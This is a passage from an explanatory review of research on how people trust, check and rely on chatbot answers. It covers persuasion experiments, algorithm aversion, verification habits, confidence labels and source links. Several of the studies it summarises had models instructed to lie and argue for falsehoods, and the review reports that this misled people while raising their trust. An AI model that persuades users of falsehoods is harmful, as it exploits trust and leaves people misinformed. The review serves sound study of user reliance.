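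Evidence from live conversations suggests that talking with a model does little to protect people from being misled. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially shift average belief in both directions. People who talked to the model promoting the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked to the model debunking it.

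This deception was deliberate, and falsehoods generated to persuade are probably more convincing than hallucinated ones. The result is still relevant to interpreting the Radboud ratings, because people rated the chatbot that misled them more highly. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

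None of the four experiments in the table varied how much was at stake. Participants who chose a medicine didn't have to take it, and fans who misjudged a chatbot's knowledge of Tolkien lost nothing. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but they wouldn't supply missing knowledge. Palod and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, and the participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

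Knowledge made a larger difference than any explanation did. Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution judged 80% of the answers correctly, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 46.7% correctly, slightly worse than chance. The group who said they knew the solution was small because the researchers had looked for people who mostly wouldn't know it. Even in that group, 29.2% of accepted answers were wrong, so the Radboud readers may have missed some errors even though they had passed their quiz.

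Palod and colleagues designed their experiment for situations in which people can't look anything up. Outside the laboratory people usually can, and they can then check an answer without expertise or a good explanation. Yet Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people kept relying on a chatbot even though they had access to fact-checking tools. Some always checked and others never did, and the researchers attribute the decision to check mainly to the user's characteristics.

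Yazan and colleagues also found that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its incorrect answers, even though they had the means to check. Liao and Sundar had shown that a friendly style raises trust in false information, but they measured trust by asking people what they thought. Yazan and colleagues measured agreement with wrong answers, which is closer to what people do.

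## An adviser that is always wrong: how trust responds to errors

People use the same chatbot repeatedly, which should give them many chances to learn how often it is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, people took advice from an assistant that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people were told the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely less on an assistant that had misled them. Without this feedback, they followed an always-wrong assistant about as often as an always-right one.

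### Thirty questions and five conversations

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions, half about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One example was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. Jones and colleagues wanted questions that people find difficult and are willing to argue about. Participants got about half of them right, no better than guessing. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.

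Participants then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, in chats of about six short messages, and then answered each question again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation tested how this record affected participants' trust. The assistant always disagreed with the participant in that conversation, and in the first two experiments it was correct about half the time, regardless of its earlier record.

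The main measure was the persuasion rate, the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer. The other was the change in confidence, on a scale from −100 (completely sure of one answer) to +100 (completely sure of the other). The researchers halved each change, so someone who went from 20% sure of one answer to 80% sure of the other moved 100 points on the scale but was recorded as moving 50.

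An unsure person might switch answers without being persuaded. To allow for this, Jones and colleagues compared the persuasion rate with a chance level of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence as a fraction. The chance level ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. Initial confidence on it averaged 21%, so the chance level was about 40%.

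### With feedback and without it

Experiment 1 had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after every conversation. Experiment 2 repeated it with 128 students who did not. The table gives the results for the fifth conversation.

| Record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback | Confidence change, with feedback | Confidence change, without feedback |
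|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 48 points | 46 points |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | 30 points | 43 points |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 19 points | 45 points |

With feedback, the gap between the 95% and 61% persuasion rates is too large to attribute to chance, although the middle group's rate does not differ clearly from either. People therefore learned something from feedback, but less than they could have. When a question has only two answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the opposite of what it recommends. Yet 61% of participants who had watched the assistant fail four times out of four still took its advice.

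The conversations also made people more confident without making them more accurate. In Experiment 1, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

### What people can learn without being told

In ordinary life, people can often judge an adviser by whether it agrees with things they already know. Experiment 2 deliberately removed this clue. Each participant's initial answers were right on two of the first four questions and wrong on the other two.

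| Participant's first answer | Always-right assistant | Always-wrong assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right (two questions) | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Wrong (two questions) | Disagrees | Agrees |

Both assistants agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, so participants who judged the assistants by their own beliefs would conclude that each was right half the time.

A person who knows the subject can judge an adviser better. Suppose Nadia is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions in her field. If her mistakes and the assistant's are unrelated, an assistant that is right 90% of the time will agree with her on about 74% of questions, and one that is always wrong will agree on only 20%. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, both with simpler forms of advice, in which people did learn how good an adviser was without feedback. Their own result applies best to subjects the user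 knows little about, which are also the subjects people are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

Participants had some ability to tell truth from falsehood. In the first conversation of Experiment 2, which covered a question they felt sure about, the assistant persuaded them 88% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But hearing falsehoods did not make them less likely to follow it later. When they afterwards rated how often the assistant made errors, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-right assistant 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0, yet they had followed the two equally often. Ratings alone would therefore make participants' reliance seem better calibrated than it was.

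Feedback outside the laboratory is rarely as good as it was in Experiment 1. People may take years to find out that advice about diet or money was wrong. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the chatbot's advice on the covering letter, and some historical or personal questions are never settled.

### Talking people out of what they know

Because Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, their students might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 addressed this by randomly assigning 420 students to receive feedback or not. It also compared conversations to a bare hint, a single message that gave an answer without reasons.

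The fifth question also changed. It was now the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The chance level was about 3%.

| | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
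| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures from the two conversation rows without saying which experiment they come from. They cover one experiment, not the whole project, which is why they don't match the 95% and 61% from Experiment 1. Persuading someone to give up a correct answer they are sure of is much harder than changing an answer that is nearly a guess. Without feedback, the difference between 48% and 38% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the assistant that was always wrong.

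The assistant that had always been right made its first error in the fifth conversation. Among people who had received feedback confirming its perfect record, 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback. Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser but left them more exposed to a good adviser's first mistake. A chatbot that is usually right is more like the good adviser than the bad one.

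The track record also affected how people responded to bare hints. This suggests they did not need rapport with the assistant to use its record, and may simply have learned whether its answer was a good signal. Conversation added persuasion and raised the overall rate from 17% to 42%.

### Human advisers

Experiment 4 replaced some of the assistants with people. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online (average age 37) and paired some of them so that one argued for an assigned answer and the other decided. The remaining deciders talked to GPT-5 because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Everyone got feedback, and advisers were right in either all or half of the first four conversations.

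Across all five conversations, the deciders ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisers' answer 65% of the time. A good record helped only the model. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

This gap probably comes more from what the advisers wrote than from people's views about machines and humans, although the abstract describes it as people trusting AI advisers more than human ones. Nobody told the deciders which kind of adviser they had. Those with GPT-5 nearly always guessed that it was an AI, but those with a human adviser guessed wrong about half the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and used far more mathematics. The human advisers were other participants, not experts. Even when arguing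 for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall"), compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

Across the four experiments, confidence in a correct answer gave people some protection against a model's false claims. At 50% confidence, people accepted false claims almost as readily as true ones. At 90%, they accepted true claims about 17 percentage points more often than false ones. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In the first three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves more expert in a subject were not.

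### Trust that starts high

In Experiment 4, people sided with GPT-5 in 83% of their first disagreements with it, on questions they had felt sure about. After it had given four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a statistically significant rise. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and trust the assistant more as it proved itself, but they wrote that trust "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained".

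This is slightly oversimplified, because GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in most of those first conversations, which made its starting figure look high. When the researchers compared conversations in which it was equally likely to be right at the start and at the end, its persuasion rate rose from 74% to 90%, though this result was weaker in another version of the analysis. A good record may therefore add some trust. Still, 74% is a high starting point for a stranger's advice, and the falls were at least as large as this rise. In Experiment 1, the assistant that was right half the time won 77% of disagreements in the first conversation and 54% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the correct answers, reliance showed no systematic change.

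### Mistake or deception?

After the last conversation, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. In Experiment 1, participants whose adviser was always wrong rated honest error 5.7 out of 7 and instructed deception 5.9. The adviser had lied as instructed and could have answered the questions correctly.

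The participants' response is understandable, because four wrong answers in a row fit both explanations, particularly on questions that many people get wrong. In Experiment 3, people who had conversations without feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as more deceptive than the always-right one, so they may have noticed something in its manner, but they still relied on it.

An attempt to deceive is a reason to distrust everything a chatbot writes, but an honest mistake about physics is only weak evidence that its advice on employment law is wrong. People who can't tell deception from honest error may give a second chance to a system that is working against them.

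### How far this carries over to ordinary chatbots

These percentages don't measure how often people believe an ordinary hallucination, because the models were arguing to persuade, which everyday chatbots usually don't do. The researchers also chose questions by how confident each participant was, which strongly affected the results. Without feedback, models changed participants' minds 89% of the time when participants were unsure, and 44% of the time when they were sure of a correct answer.

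Even in everyday use, a chatbot can stick to a mistake without anyone telling it to. When Lachenmaier and colleagues challenged GPT-4o's wrong answers, it rarely corrected them.

The first three experiments recruited undergraduates at one American university, and every group in Experiment 4 received feedback. The finding that people fail to adjust without feedback therefore comes entirely from students. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, had five short chats in one sitting, and were told not to look anything up. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has had far more opportunity to notice its errors.

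The models did not always follow their instructions either. They gave up the argument in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a falsehood, and did so more often as the session went on. Jones and colleagues suggest that the growing context may have made the model less likely to follow its instructions. But in the last conversation of Experiment 3, the model also had to argue with someone who was right and sure of it, which is at least as good an explanation.

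### When people abandon a better forecaster

Older research found people making the opposite mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five studies in which participants and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data, such as how well business school applicants would go on to perform. In four of the studies, some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the actual results, some made their own forecasts, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

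The model forecast more accurately than people did in every study. In the first, its forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for the participants' own. In a task about air travel, the humans made nearly twice as much error as the model. Yet people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human forecasts, and the effect was clear in three of the four studies. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and illustrate it with a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops trusting a GPS that makes the same mistake.

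Feedback explains much of why people desert a good model after seeing it err but keep following a chatbot that is always wrong. Everyone who watched the statistical model also saw the true results, so they knew about every miss. In the first study, participants who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.0 out of 5, against 2.7 for their own forecasts. Confidence in the model was about 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Jones and colleagues also found that trust starts high and drops once errors become visible. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) likewise report that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, and point out how widely people already rely on algorithmic advice.

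Participants also had to commit to the statistical model before seeing its next forecast, and it gave no reasons. People using a chatbot can read its argument before accepting or rejecting each answer. That freedom may reduce aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

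### When asking the chatbot is optional

Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had to talk to the adviser, but Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people decide whether to ask. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A version of ChatGPT was available beside each puzzle, and hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation.

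In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people without one. Those with access were also about 12 points more confident, even though roughly half of the chatbot's answers were faulty.

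Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have reached the faulty answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Following an answer also doesn't show that someone failed to think about it, since a person can think hard about the bat-and-ball problem and still say 10 cents.

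In the third experiment, half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The table covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

| | Correct answers followed | Faulty answers followed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

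People became much better at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, but still followed more than half of the bad ones. The same group received both a bonus and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. That group solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot, against 42.4% for the others, so these people were probably thinking harder in general as well as learning to distrust the chatbot. Jones and colleagues' Experiment 3 varied only the feedback.

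In the first experiment, people who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and followed more of its faulty answers.

### What a single error does

One error lowers reliance most clearly when the user finds out about it and does worse because of it. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people learned the outcome after each prediction. Their trust in an accurate system generally grew, but it dropped right after a case in which they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they had. Confident errors do longer-lasting damage. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong answers lowered trust over many later interactions. When the errors affected only one type of question, people lost trust in the system for that type, which is the specificity Lee and See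 recommend.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by how much people bid to use an AI tool. The 577 participants first watched the tool draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then placed their bids, with a reward of 50 cents if the tool drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

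These bids were low, and they varied less than the tool's success rate did. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth about 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents for that 20-cent drop in value. Participants had to write the instructions to the tool themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected people to be more put off by a tool that fails at something simple. Everyone saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error lowers bids.

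How much one error *should* lower trust depends on how much experience a person already has. Suppose Tom has seen a chatbot get nine out of 10 answers right. One more error lowers its accuracy from 90% to nine out of 11, or 82%. If he has seen it get 90 out of 100 right, the same error lowers its accuracy only to 89%. A long-standing user whose trust barely falls after an invented reference may be judging the chatbot as a whole quite well, but it would be a mistake to go on trusting its references.

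An error has no effect on reliance if the user never identifies it, as in Experiment 2. Some errors that users identify also have little effect on their stated trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said their experiences with hallucinations had not changed their trust. The type of error may matter too. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compared reactions to different chatbot errors and apologies, classified 17.5% of reactions to hallucinations as distrust, versus 9.2% of reactions to other factual errors.

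### Winning trust back

If an error does damage trust, it may matter who corrects it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly bot that made small talk and then repeated a common misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew itself, a second chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a web page.

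All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally, but people trusted Drew more when it corrected itself. They rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 on a seven-point scale in that case, compared with 4.79 when Dr. Kerry made the correction and 4.76 when the web page did. Some people who saw Drew correct itself took this as a sign of honesty. One person in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me".

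Self-correction left Drew with higher ratings than the other two methods did. Sen and Lee conclude that it repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but their experiment can't rule out some loss of trust, because they measured trustworthiness only at the end and had no group in which Drew made no mistake. The study also covers only one error in one session, and it measured what people thought of Drew, not whether they took its advice afterwards.

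Drew could correct itself because the researchers knew which statement was false and scripted the correction. A real chatbot has to find its own mistakes, and it may "correct" something that was right, as a version of DeepSeek-R1 often did in Lachenmaier and colleagues' tests. If users take every correction as a sign of honesty, a false one could raise their trust just as the chatbot misleads them.

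## Checking answers: what users do, and whether confidence labels and source links help

The scripted bot Drew could correct itself, but users of real chatbots usually have to find mistakes on their own. The consultancy Analysis Group (2026) summarises a review by Laura O'Laughlin, Simon Blanchard and Aaron Garvey of research on how consumers respond to hallucinated advice. The review separates three things that researchers often treat as one: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification and reliance. Recent studies show that people sometimes doubt an answer without checking it, and sometimes find a mistake but use the answer anyway.

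### What makes people doubt an answer

App reviews show which errors people notice and mind enough to report. For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps from 2022 to 2024. They narrowed these to about 20,000 by searching for phrases such as "made up" and "wrong info". An algorithm then ranked the remaining reviews by how likely they were to describe a hallucination, and two researchers read the top 1,000 and confirmed that 350 described hallucinations. Of these, 38% complained of a factual error, 25% of nonsense or an irrelevant reply, and 15% of something invented, such as a spice that does not exist.

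Massenon and colleagues estimate that 1.75% of the filtered reviews (350 of 20,000) describe hallucinations. But nobody read 19,000 of those reviews, so the true share could be much higher, and even the true share wouldn't show how often the apps hallucinate. Reviews that reported a hallucination gave 1.8 stars on average, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. That gap is probably exaggerated, because the ranking favoured reviews with low ratings and strongly negative language.

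Many of the reported errors are obvious without checking. One travel guide listed Paris as the capital of England, and another app gave the date of the same event as a Saturday and then as a Tuesday. Users who believe a fabricated answer have no reason to complain about it, so the reviews contain little evidence about the convincing ones.

People also report noticing errors this way. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany or Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. About two thirds had noticed a hallucination, and 14% weren't sure whether they had. Of those who had noticed one, 58% said they recognized it by its poor content, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. The paper recommends using intuition when there is no way to check. That may work for absurd claims, but Palod and colleagues' participants had little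 else to rely on, and they accepted about half of the wrong answers.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed sixteen academic researchers using chatbots, instead of asking them to recall how they had used them. The participants spent half an hour on tasks they had already planned and talked through what they were doing. Nobody told them beforehand that the study was about checking answers, so they had little reason to check more than usual.

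An important reason users checked an answer was that it conflicted with something they already knew. They also checked when a summary didn't sound like the paper it summarised, when a bold claim had no reference, and when the chatbot had merged two items in a list. In one case, the answer cited at most five references, although the accompanying list had 33.

None of these cues worked reliably. Neatly formatted references reassured one participant but worried another, who had seen invented references before. Familiar names and concepts often led people to accept an answer. But one participant who was new to a topic accepted a suggestion because it was unfamiliar: "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." People who are new to a subject have the most to gain from checking answers, but they have little knowledge to check them against.

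### How checks go wrong

When the researchers doubted an answer, they usually tried to find the original source. They opened links, searched for titles in Google Scholar, looked up authors, asked the chatbot for references or tried a second chatbot. These checks were sensible, but several failed.

One participant asked for sources three times and got invented references in perfect academic style. Two others followed links to outdated or missing pages. Some people opened the right paper and searched it for the chatbot's wording, but found nothing because the chatbot had paraphrased. Another participant distrusted a research tool's answers but believed it when it wrongly labelled a paper a systematic review, and so threw out a paper that might have been useful.

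A check that seems to succeed can also lead users to trust text they haven't checked. One participant, who had met inaccurate quotations before, looked up the second of several quotations in a summary. The chatbot had made it by joining parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph. The participant accepted it as correct and didn't check the others, though even an exact match would have been weak evidence that they were accurate.

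Agreement between two chatbots is also weaker evidence than it seems, because models are trained on much of the same text and can make the same mistake. One participant was reassured when Gemini and ChatGPT listed some of the same arguments. Opening a source that both models cite would be a better check.

Some participants checked the conversation itself. One had asked for papers on storytelling in health research, got papers on something else, and scrolled back to see whether the request had been unclear. The chatbot's first reply had mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but hadn't supplied any papers about it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this an "illusion of relevance", in which a reply repeats the user's request and then fails to answer it. Two participants opened new chats to keep the conversation consistent. This is a little evidence of how people cope with long conversations,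 though the study didn't measure whether opening new chats helped.

### Do people check as often as they say?

In the German-language survey, 38% of respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. But some who said they always verified answers also said they relied on ChatGPT's summaries without checking them. They may not think of a summary as an answer that needs checking.

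A much larger American survey got a very different figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues' *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) asked 1,000 people who use AI at least monthly how often they took various steps to verify answers. Only 14 said they always verified, though it is unclear what they meant by "always"; 39 said they never did, and the rest checked some of the time. The two surveys asked different questions, and the German-language one recruited through a university, LinkedIn and e-mail, which may have attracted careful users. The paper on the German-language survey also cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which only 27% of users in Germany verified AI-generated content.

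Checking seems most worthwhile for health information. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they looked for health information online, and 63 had used chatbots. Of those 63, 12 cross-checked what the chatbot told them and 30 followed its advice, so at least 18 followed the advice without cross-checking it.

With so few people, the share who cross-check could plausibly be from about 11% to 30%. People were less likely to cross-check or follow advice from chatbots than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media. Some may not have checked chatbots' advice because they didn't intend to follow it, so the low rate of checking doesn't show that people found chatbots especially convincing.

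The 16 academics were not always careful either. Nine said they did not trust language models but used them because they were useful. Six put off checking until they needed the information for their own work. This saves effort if they discard most of what they find, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Even if it does, a person may have forgotten by then which claims came from the chatbot, as in the experiments on source confusion.

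Six participants noticed inaccuracies and carried on without further checks. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 when the paper was about GPT-4v, and decided that "it kind of doesn't matter because it amounts to the same thing". That is reasonable if the version doesn't matter to the task. The same participant did check where the paper's dataset came from, because they needed that information. An experiment that counted every accepted error as overreliance would not show whether the error mattered to the user's task.

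Gemini had a built-in double-check button, but neither of the two participants the paper lists as Gemini users pressed it. This is weak evidence about Gemini users in general, but it is consistent with Liao and Sundar's finding that half of the people with an optional verification tool didn't use it.

### What "85% confident" means to people

Checking every answer takes time, and confidence labels are meant to show users which answers most need checking. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, first interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of these labels in a chatbot. All eight liked the idea, but they disagreed about what the labels meant.

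Some interviewees thought a confidence percentage meant the chance that the whole answer was right. Others thought it meant the share of the answer that was right, or the share that matched the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

These interpretations lead to different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot gives the dose of a medicine and labels the answer 85% confident. Someone who reads this as a 15% chance of a wrong dose will look up the dose, while someone who thinks the chatbot has already looked it up may take the medicine.

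A confidence label could use the probability that a model gives to its own answer, which researchers can measure. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with readers' estimates of whether the answer was right. The 301 participants saw the model's explanation but not its probability. They judged answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all of which newer models have replaced.

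For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models gave the right one the higher probability about 75–78% of the time. Readers, judging from the explanations, gave it the higher estimate only 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at recognising right answers. Readers trusted an answer least when its explanation began "I am not sure", more when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most when it began "I am sure".

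Confidence wording helps readers if it matches the model's real confidence. To test this, the researchers analyzed only the existing judgments where it did, such as those where a model with low confidence had written "I am not sure". In those judgments, readers' estimates were more accurate and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But this only simulated a chatbot whose wording always matches. The participants had also seen plenty of mismatched wording, and people who used such a chatbot might respond more strongly to its wording or stop noticing it.

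Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Reasoning* that people adopted more of an AI's advice when its reasoning sounded certain and less when it sounded uncertain. This helps people only if the AI sounds more certain when it is right than when it is wrong.

### First impressions, then the correct answer

In their main experiment, Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question. The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a medicine for high blood pressure. Half of the possible answers were wrong. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

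Each person saw one of six designs: a plain answer, a high or low confidence label, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with wording that sounded confident or doubtful. They looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the chatbot. The researchers then told them whether the answer was right, and they rated the chatbot again.

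Before the correct answer appeared, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 for accuracy on a five-point scale. The choice of design also made little difference. People trusted confidence labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. This may be because "high confidence" sounds better than "85%".

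The confidence level shown affected people's judgments more than the indicator's design did. People who saw an indicator rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 for accuracy and those marked as low confidence 3.62. Whether an answer was right or wrong made about the same difference to their ratings.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right, so half of the indicators were misleading. The effects of the indicator and of the answer's correctness were roughly additive, so the averages can be combined to estimate the effect of more or less accurate indicators.

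| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator matches the truth | 3.85 | 3.54 | 0.31 |
| Indicator contradicts the truth | 3.70 | 3.69 | 0.01 |

A perfect indicator would double the gap, which would still be small, and a consistently wrong one would remove it. This agrees with the results of Steyvers and colleagues. People respond to signs of confidence whether or not the signs are accurate, so the accuracy of the estimate behind a label limits how useful the label can be.

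Once people knew whether the answer was right, its correctness strongly affected their trust and overall impression, while the design had no clear effect on either. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by an average of 1.42 points if it was wrong.

This is to be expected, because a confidence label is evidence about whether an answer is right, and it adds nothing once someone knows. The label's reliability could still matter, since a chatbot that marks a wrong answer as doubtful is more useful than one that marks it as certain. But each person saw only one answer, which isn't enough to judge how reliable the labels are.

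The labels did affect people's first impressions, and without feedback people have nothing else to act on. The result therefore doesn't show that labels are useless in practice.

Warren and colleagues also conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly. Trust fell more on average after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low-confidence one (0.41). But high confidence had also raised people's first impressions, so their trust had more room to fall. The interviews are more direct evidence. When asked to imagine a confident answer that turned out to be wrong, one teenager said, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." The interviewees found a correct answer given with low confidence confusing but acceptable.

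People trusted the medical answers less than the others, regardless of which design they saw. In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% had said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 42% for role-play and games. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, but they found no clear difference between topics in how much the indicators affected perceived accuracy.

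The experiment measured only opinions. Participants did not have to use the answers, and they could not open the sources because the icons were part of a picture. The experiment can show whether source icons look reassuring, but not whether sources help people find mistakes.

A label for the whole answer also doesn't show which part is doubtful. One interviewee wanted the chatbot to highlight the parts that needed checking. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested a design that coloured every phrase by how likely it was to be factual. People preferred and trusted this design, and found answers easier to check. However, Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

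A label can mark a doubtful sentence, but it can't warn the tenant about a clause that the summary left out.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links that people could open. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system called Theta had answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. Participants had agreed not to search the web themselves.

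| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

The gap in the first row is negative because the researchers chose surprising facts that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

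Which format is best depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, where Theta was right half the time, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone, 51.5% with sources and explanations, and 47.7% with explanations alone. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be about 69%, 74% and 72%. Explanations encourage people to agree with the model, which is usually correct when the model is good, but they also encourage people to agree with its remaining errors.

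Explanations can also reveal a mistake. For the question about Brazil, Theta answered yes but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent.

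So about seven in ten still accepted an answer that its explanation contradicted. The effect of contradictions is also less certain than that of sources, because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. But looking for contradictions takes almost no effort, and it works even when a chatbot provides no links.

Asking for more explanation seems to help less. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT and then tried again using follow-up requests, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19. In 11 cases, someone got the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources.

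### Do people open the links?

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, each person saw source links with four of eight answers, and most people never opened one.

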